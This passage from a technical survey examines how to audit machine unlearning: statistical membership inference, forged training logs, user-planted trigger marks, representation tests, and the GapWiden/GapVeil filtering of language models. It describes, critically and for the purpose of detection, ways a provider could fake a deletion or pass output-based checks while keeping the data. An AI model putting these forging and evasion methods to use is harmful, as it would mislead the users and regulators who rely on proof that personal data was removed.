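The last term grows as the forgotten examples become less like the data the attack learned from. Sun and colleagues say this proves that the mismatch is unavoidable, but the result is only an upper bound, and the actual error could be small even when the bound is large. The objection also doesn't apply to every attack, since U-LiRA and RULI learn what forgotten examples look like from shadow models that have unlearned them.

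Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), makes no decision about individual examples. It assumes that the features of the forget set are a mixture:

forget features ≈ (1 − ρ) · features of training examples + ρ · features of unseen examples

The auditor looks for the ρ that fits best and reports it as the forgetting rate. A basic version matches the spread and correlations of the features. A more accurate one, SMI-M, maps them into a space where each set becomes a single average: μₘ for training examples, μₙ for unseen ones and μᵤ for the forget set. The best fit is then

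ρ = ⟨μᵤ − μₘ, μₙ − μₘ⟩ / ‖μₙ − μₘ‖²

limited to values between 0 and 1. The fraction measures how far the forget set has moved along the line from training examples to unseen ones. If a feature averages 10 for training examples, 6 for unseen examples and 7 for the forget set, ρ is 3/4. To show how much the result depends on the sample, the auditor draws new samples from the forget set, repeats the calculation on each, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the values.

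SMI takes very little computation. On CIFAR-100, SMI-M with 200 resamples took 4.3 seconds once the features were available, while training one shadow model took 41 minutes. SMI needs at least about 20 forgotten examples per class.

On models retrained without a random 5% or 10% of a dataset such as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, SMI-M gave forgetting rates of roughly 90% to 94%. Sun and colleagues compared these rates with the share of forget examples that several attacks, including LiRA, classified as unseen. SMI-M came closest to 100%, while LiRA's share was usually between 83% and 90%.

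This comparison is weaker evidence for SMI-M than it appears. A retrained model has seen none of the forget examples, so an audit that always answered "unseen" would score 100%. As with the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, the auditor also needs to know how SMI-M scores on an original model, where the correct score is 0%.

The retrained models all scored below 100%, so a provider who set that as the pass mark would reject every one of them. Part of the shortfall may come from the limit on ρ, which cuts off chance errors above 100% but not those below. For a ResNet-18 with 5% of CIFAR-100 forgotten, retraining scored 89.8%, SCRUB 76.3%, fine-tuning 63.0% and Fisher forgetting 32.5%. SCRUB is therefore about 24 points short of complete removal but about 14 points short of retraining, and the auditor knows the second figure only because a retrained model was available.

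### When the mixture assumption is wrong

SMI replaces the retrained model with known training examples and unseen examples, and assumes that the forgotten examples are a mixture of the two. This substitution can fail for the same reason as in SDE. If the forgotten photographs are unusually hard, they may resemble unseen ones even in the original model, and SMI will overstate how much unlearning has removed.

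The mixture assumption brings its own errors. A forgetting rate of 75% could mean that the model has forgotten three quarters of the examples and remembers the rest completely, or that every example is three quarters forgotten. The difference matters to a user whose photograph is in the remembered quarter. Over-unlearning is worse because it can look like success. If the forget set's average in the earlier example were 4 instead of 7, the fraction would be 1.5, which the limit would reduce to a perfect score of 1.

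In an extreme case, Sun and colleagues imitated unlearning with adversarial examples (images altered to mislead the model) and estimated a ρ far above 10. They suggest treating such a value as a warning, which is sensible, but the auditor must then look at ρ before applying the limit. The auditor should also check how well the best mixture fits. The range from resampling doesn't help with this check, because it only covers chance in the choice of forget examples and would be just as narrow if the assumption were false.

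SMI-M's result also depends on its bandwidth, which plays the same role as σ in SDE. For the retrained ResNet-18 above, the result was 89.8% at the standard bandwidth, 77.7% at half of it, and 24.4% at a quarter of it. Sun and colleagues could identify the standard bandwidth as the best because they knew the model had never trained on the forget set. An auditor without a retrained model could choose a setting that made almost any method look bad.

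Neither SDE nor SMI comes with experiments on language models, the models that most need an audit without retraining. TOFU would be a reasonable test for both methods, since its original and retrained models take little compute to produce and the correct audit result is known for each. However, TOFU may have too few examples. Its largest forget set has 400 questions, and with subsets of 400 images, SDE's F1 for the smaller network on CIFAR-10 was only 0.45 to 0.69.

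## Evidence for someone who does not trust the provider

A research audit tests whether an unlearning method removes data when someone runs it as described. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition, for instance, ran the entries themselves. A user who has asked a provider to delete a photograph also needs to know whether the provider ran the method and now uses the resulting model, because a provider could publish an excellent audit and keep using the original model.

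### Why weights and logs can't prove removal

The obvious evidence to ask for is a training log, which records the weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next step. A verifier repeats each step from the recorded weights and accepts the log if the result is within a small tolerance τ of the next recorded weights. The tolerance is there because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that such a log can't prove that a provider has removed anything:

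1. Each training step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average.
2. For every step that used the deleted photograph, the provider can look for a batch without the photograph that gives nearly the same step.
3. Swapping in those batches produces a log that passes verification and doesn't contain the photograph, although the weights haven't changed.
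4. The same final weights are therefore consistent with training on the photograph and with training without it, so neither the weights nor the log can prove removal.
5. An auditor can only check the procedure, meaning that the provider used a suitable algorithm and ran it correctly under outside scrutiny.

Replacing the data in a log in this way is called forging. A dataset D′ forges D if, for every step from wᵢ to wᵢ₊₁ in a log of training on D, some batch B′ from D′ satisfies

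‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, B′)‖ ≤ τ

where g is the rule that computes the next weights from the current ones and a batch.

Training logs were originally meant to prove who trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the whole log, which is hard. But a provider faking a deletion already has the real log and needs to alter only the steps that used the deleted data.

Larger batches make forging easier. If the steps produced by single examples have variance σ², the steps produced by batches of b examples have variance σ²/b. The probability that a batch's step is more than τ from the average step is then at most σ²/(bτ²), and any two steps within τ of the average are within 2τ of each other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that forging always becomes possible with large enough batches. But with σ = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the bound guarantees nothing until a batch has more than 100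 million examples, and the MNIST training set has only 60,000. Experiments are needed to determine whether a provider could forge a log in practice.

### How precise and how cheap forging is

Thudi and colleagues tried it on LeNet-5, a small network trained on MNIST. For each step, they drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one that came closest. With batches of 1,000 images the error was about 10⁻⁶, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the batches from only 1,000 of the images.

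Forging a log that omits k examples from a training run with N passes takes about k·N·M gradient calculations, where M is the number of batches tried for each step. Retraining the MNIST network with batches of 1,000 takes 60·N gradient calculations, so forging a log that omits one image takes more computation than retraining when M is above 60. If each pass had millions of batches, omitting one example would take far less computation than retraining. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, reused forged batches across examples, which cut the computation needed to prepare a forged log for every training example by a factor of about a thousand. They produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

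A forged log is convincing only if its errors look like ordinary hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured that noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). For LeNet on MNIST, repeating a step on the same graphics card changed the weights by about 10⁻⁸, and repeating it on a different card changed them by about 10⁻⁷, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out. When they forged whole batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise at the usual numerical precision, and still about 100 times larger in a low-precision format with much more noise.

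Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect. The error ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times. It was smallest when the model already had a low loss on the example, because such an example barely affects the step. But a provider would have to forge every step that used the example, including the early ones, when the loss is usually high.

Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. A verifier who sets it at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest provider who trained on a different kind of card, since the difference between cards reached 10⁻⁶ in one setting. A tolerance loose enough to accept that provider might also accept the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues. If the verifier has the original hardware and software and turns off the optimisations that cause the noise, honest steps repeat exactly and the tolerance can be zero. According to Suliman and colleagues, earlier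 work proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason to expect that forgeries can be detected. They show that the data points whose gradients match a given gradient to within τ occupy a tiny part of the space of possible data. Under their assumptions, the volume of that part shrinks like τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model. They conclude that a forger would need highly unusual data, which statistical tests on the logged batches could reveal.

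That seems too optimistic for the forgeries described above, which contain only real images from the original dataset. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 images from MNIST, so a close match may exist even if such matches are extremely rare. Each image in a forgery would look normal, so testing the images one by one wouldn't catch it, though testing how the provider combined them might.

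### What forging leaves of statistical audits

The argument by Thudi and colleagues defeats the claim that a model has unlearned data just because its weights could have come from training without that data. They say it also invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning, but the (ε, δ) definition concerns how probable an outcome is, and forging shows only that the outcome is possible. A fair coin can come up heads a hundred times in a row, yet anyone who saw this would doubt that the coin was fair. Similarly, retraining could produce the original model if it drew exactly the forged batches, but with random batches this would almost never happen.

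Thudi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply by pointing out that a provider could choose a sampling rule under which the forged batches are as likely as the real ones were. Such a rule would depart from the training procedure the retrained model is supposed to follow, and an auditor can exclude it by fixing the sampling rule in advance. The audits in the earlier sections, in which the auditor runs the training and unlearning many times, therefore still measure whether a method works. Kong and colleagues likewise say that their results do not affect the use of membership inference as an internal audit before a model is released.

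Forging matters more when a user attacks a deployed model and accuses the provider of keeping their data. Kong and colleagues argue that the provider can raise reasonable doubt by producing a forged log. However, they couldn't forge valid logs for outliers, and they proved that doing so is impossible for linear models. A provider would therefore find it hardest to use a forged log against people with unusual data, who also tend to be the most exposed to membership inference.

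### Checking the procedure instead

For step 5, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the provider proves cryptographically that it carried out a particular calculation. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because a provider could find forged batches and then honestly compute with them. The auditor also needs some control over where the data came from.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) builds on this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known ways of forging: picking the best of many random batches, and replacing the deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. Someone other than the provider could choose the random seed before training, so that the provider can't select convenient batches afterwards.

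Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only which procedure the provider ran. If the procedure was gradient ascent, the user still needs research audits to know how much gradient ascent removes. Proof that the provider retrained from scratch on the right data would establish both the procedure and its effect, but approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, draw a different conclusion from forging. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a guarantee against revealing it to a model that never trained on the data but might reveal private information anyway. They want unlearning to mean a statistical limit on how often a model produces unwanted outputs, such as private information. This would be useful to many people and doesn't require a retrained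 model. But it only guarantees suppression, so it doesn't help a user who wants the data's influence gone. The user would also still have to trust that the provider tested the same model it deploys.

### Marking your own data

Users can gather some evidence themselves if they prepare before training. Sommer and colleagues proposed the best-known system for this, Athena. A user adds a small pattern to some of their photographs and gives those photographs a chosen label, such as the wrong age group. A model trained on them learns to link the pattern to the label, the same way it would learn a trigger planted by an attacker. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new photographs with the pattern and counts how often it answers with the chosen label.

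The count gives a simple statistical test. Let p be the rate of chosen answers if the marked photographs still influence the model, and q the rate if they don't. The number of chosen answers in n queries then follows a binomial distribution with rate p or q. The user picks a cut-off c and concludes that the data is still there if the count is at least c:

chance of a false accusation = Pr[Binomial(n, q) ≥ c]

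chance of missing a failure to delete = Pr[Binomial(n, p) < c]

If the mark works 80% of the time before deletion, and a model that never saw it gives the chosen answer 10% of the time, 30 queries with a cut-off of 15 keep both error rates below one in 10,000. If the mark works only 30% of the time, the best cut-off is around six, and the error rates rise to about 7% and 8%. Sommer and colleagues reported that when 5% of users marked half of their data, 30 queries kept both error rates below one in a thousand.

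A user can estimate p by testing the mark before asking for deletion, and q by testing patterns that nobody has planted. The user therefore needs no retrained model, which is a large advantage over most membership inference attacks. But the method only works for someone who marked their data before training, and the marks are wrong labels, so a model could perform worse if too many people used them.

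The test is also much better at exposing a failure than at confirming a deletion. If the mark still works, that is evidence that the deletion failed. If it has stopped working, the provider may have removed the photographs' influence, or only the link between pattern and label, in which case the model may still retain information about the user's face.

A dishonest provider can exploit the same weakness. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that flaws in existing checks let a provider keep the data while appearing to have removed it. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a provider could pass output-based checks about 97% of the time without changing the model's internal representations. Any test that relies only on a model's answers has this problem, because the provider controls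 the answers.

Zhou and colleagues propose examining the model's internal representations instead. Their test runs the original and unlearned models on the same inputs and measures how far the representations of the forgotten examples have shifted, compared with those of similar retained examples. In their experiments, the test was right about 95% to 99% of the time on average and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It assumes that the auditor has the real original model and can trust the software that extracts the representations. The test also doesn't show whether the provider deploys the model it submitted.

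### The gap between the original and the unlearned model

In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed making auditability a separate requirement for unlearning language models, alongside forgetting, retained ability and resistance to membership inference. They use the word for evidence of deletion that a provider can compute from its own models. For an answer y to a question x, the gap is

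G(x, y) = average over the answer's tokens of [ln p₀(token) − ln pᵤ(token)]

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and pᵤ the probability under the unlearned one, each given the question and the preceding tokens. If unlearning lowers every token of an answer from 90% to 30%, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a retained answer goes from 90% to 88%, the gap is about 0.02. The auditability score is an AUC, the chance that a random forgotten answer has a larger gap than a random retained one.

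They tested eleven unlearning methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. Of the other seven, GradAscent, GradDiff and WGA rely on gradient ascent, NPO trains the model to disfavour the forgotten answers, CEU edits its internal representations, and PDU and SatImp reshape its output probabilities. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors, and for a 7-billion-parameter one on the two parts of MUSE:

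| Method | TOFU | MUSE, news | MUSE, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.646 |
| DPO | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.658 |
| GradAscent | 0.623 | 0.681 | 0.574 |
| GradDiff | 0.968 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| PDU | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.958 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.529 |
| SatImp | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| SimNPO | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.839 |
| UNDIAL | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.918 |
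| WGA | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Tiwary and colleagues treat a score below 0.95 on TOFU as a failure. By that standard, nine methods pass on TOFU, but only four pass on each part of MUSE. Scores also vary with model size. SatImp scores 1.000 here, but on the same TOFU task it scores 0.776 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.755 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A provider therefore can't assume that a method auditable on one model will be auditable on another.

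The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Tiwary and colleagues computed four statistics for every method, including the gap, and reported whichever separated the two sets best. The choice of statistic can matter a great deal. In one experiment, GradDiff scored 1.0 on three of them and 0.0 on the fourth. A provider with something to hide could likewise pick the statistic that suited it, so an auditor should fix the statistic in advance.

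### A change is not a match

A large gap on the forgotten answers shows that the model has changed on them. It doesn't show that the model now resembles a retrained one, because the formula doesn't include the retrained model. On TOFU, for example, the model unlearned with GradDiff recovered only 1.6% of the key words in the answers it was supposed to keep, yet its auditability score was 0.968. The model was badly damaged, slightly more so on the forgotten answers.

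For methods with low scores, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage called GapWiden, which directly increases the gap on forgotten answers until it reaches 6 and keeps it near zero on retained ones. A gap of 6 makes the typical token about 400 times less probable than it was under the original model. If the original model gave each token 90% and a retrained model would give it 40%, the right gap would be only about 0.8. GapWiden can therefore raise the auditability score by over-unlearning. Results from the study's own attack, which looks for abnormal answers, support this. GapWiden raised the attacker's advantage from 0.11 to 0.26 against CEU and tripled it to 0.30 against gradient ascent, on a scale where 0.5 is perfect detection.

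A second stage, GapVeil, hides this side effect from users. It works as follows:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the draft's gap, or another of the four statistics, from the original and unlearned models.
3. If the value is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise the original model writes another draft, without the content words of the rejected ones. It can do this up to three times.
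5. If no draft passes, the user receives the one with the lowest value.

With both stages in place, the average auditability score on the TOFU task rose from 0.944 to 0.997, and the score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. Retained knowledge improved because the original model is writing the answers again. On MUSE news, retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this drop to the overlap between forgotten and retained texts, which caused the system to reject correct answers.

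GapVeil does not give someone who asked for erasure what they wanted. The original model stays in use, with everything it learned from the forget set, and the unlearned model only filters its answers. Step 5 means that even this suppression can fail. The filter can also make the system give false answers. One of TOFU's invented authors teaches at a university, but after the filter rejected that answer, the system replied that she had no ties to any educational institution. A real person might prefer the original answer. Tiwary and colleagues add that anyone who obtained the confidential weights might be able to use the gap to recover the deleted data.

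The gap also doesn't help a user who distrusts the provider, because only the provider has both models and the user has to believe its figures. An outside auditor with access to both models could check the calculation, and would then have good evidence that the provider had changed something. The auditor would still need a retrained model or another reference to find out whether it was the right change.

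### What access each audit needs

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marker test | Queries, and marked data in the training set | Change the answers without changing what the model learned |
| Population attack | Queries that return probabilities, plus forgotten and unseen examples | The same |
| Per-example attack | The above, plus similar data, the training and unlearning recipes, and computing power for shadow models | The same, or supply a false recipe |
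| Tests of features, or relearning | Weights, or internal activations for feature tests; sometimes a retrained model too | Submit one model and deploy another |
| Probability gap | Token probabilities from the original and unlearned models | The same, or widen the gap artificially |
| Log check | The full log, the training data and code, and preferably the same hardware | Forge the log if the tolerance is loose |
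| Lower bound on ε | The code and data, and the power to train and unlearn many times | Run a different method in practice |

More access generally gives stronger evidence about the method, but no row by itself shows that the audited model is the one answering the public's queries. To establish that, an auditor would need access to the provider's servers, or a cryptographic link between the audited weights and each answer.

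The auditor should also choose the test. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that a model can pass one verification test and fail another, and warn that providers may publish only the favourable results.

### What regulators require

An individual user can do little beyond sending queries, but a data protection authority can demand more. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. It also lets authorities obtain the information they need for an investigation, enter premises and inspect equipment. An authority could therefore ask for the logs, code and weights listed in the table, though it may lack the computing power and expertise to use them.

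In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, whether directly or through queries. The Board expects authorities to examine the provider's documentation, including its tests against attacks such as membership inference. In some cases, an authority may order a provider to delete a model it developed with unlawfully processed data.

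According to Kong and colleagues, the UK's data protection authority and the US standards institute NIST list membership inference as a threat to the privacy of training data.

The Board's opinion sets a standard for what people can get out of a model. This standard is closer to the output guarantees that Alkhatib and colleagues want than to the (ε, δ) definition. The opinion doesn't give a test for whether a provider has removed one person's data from a model, or specify how close an unlearned model must be to a retrained one. A provider that must justify an approximate deletion therefore has to choose its own evidence and defend that choice to the authority.
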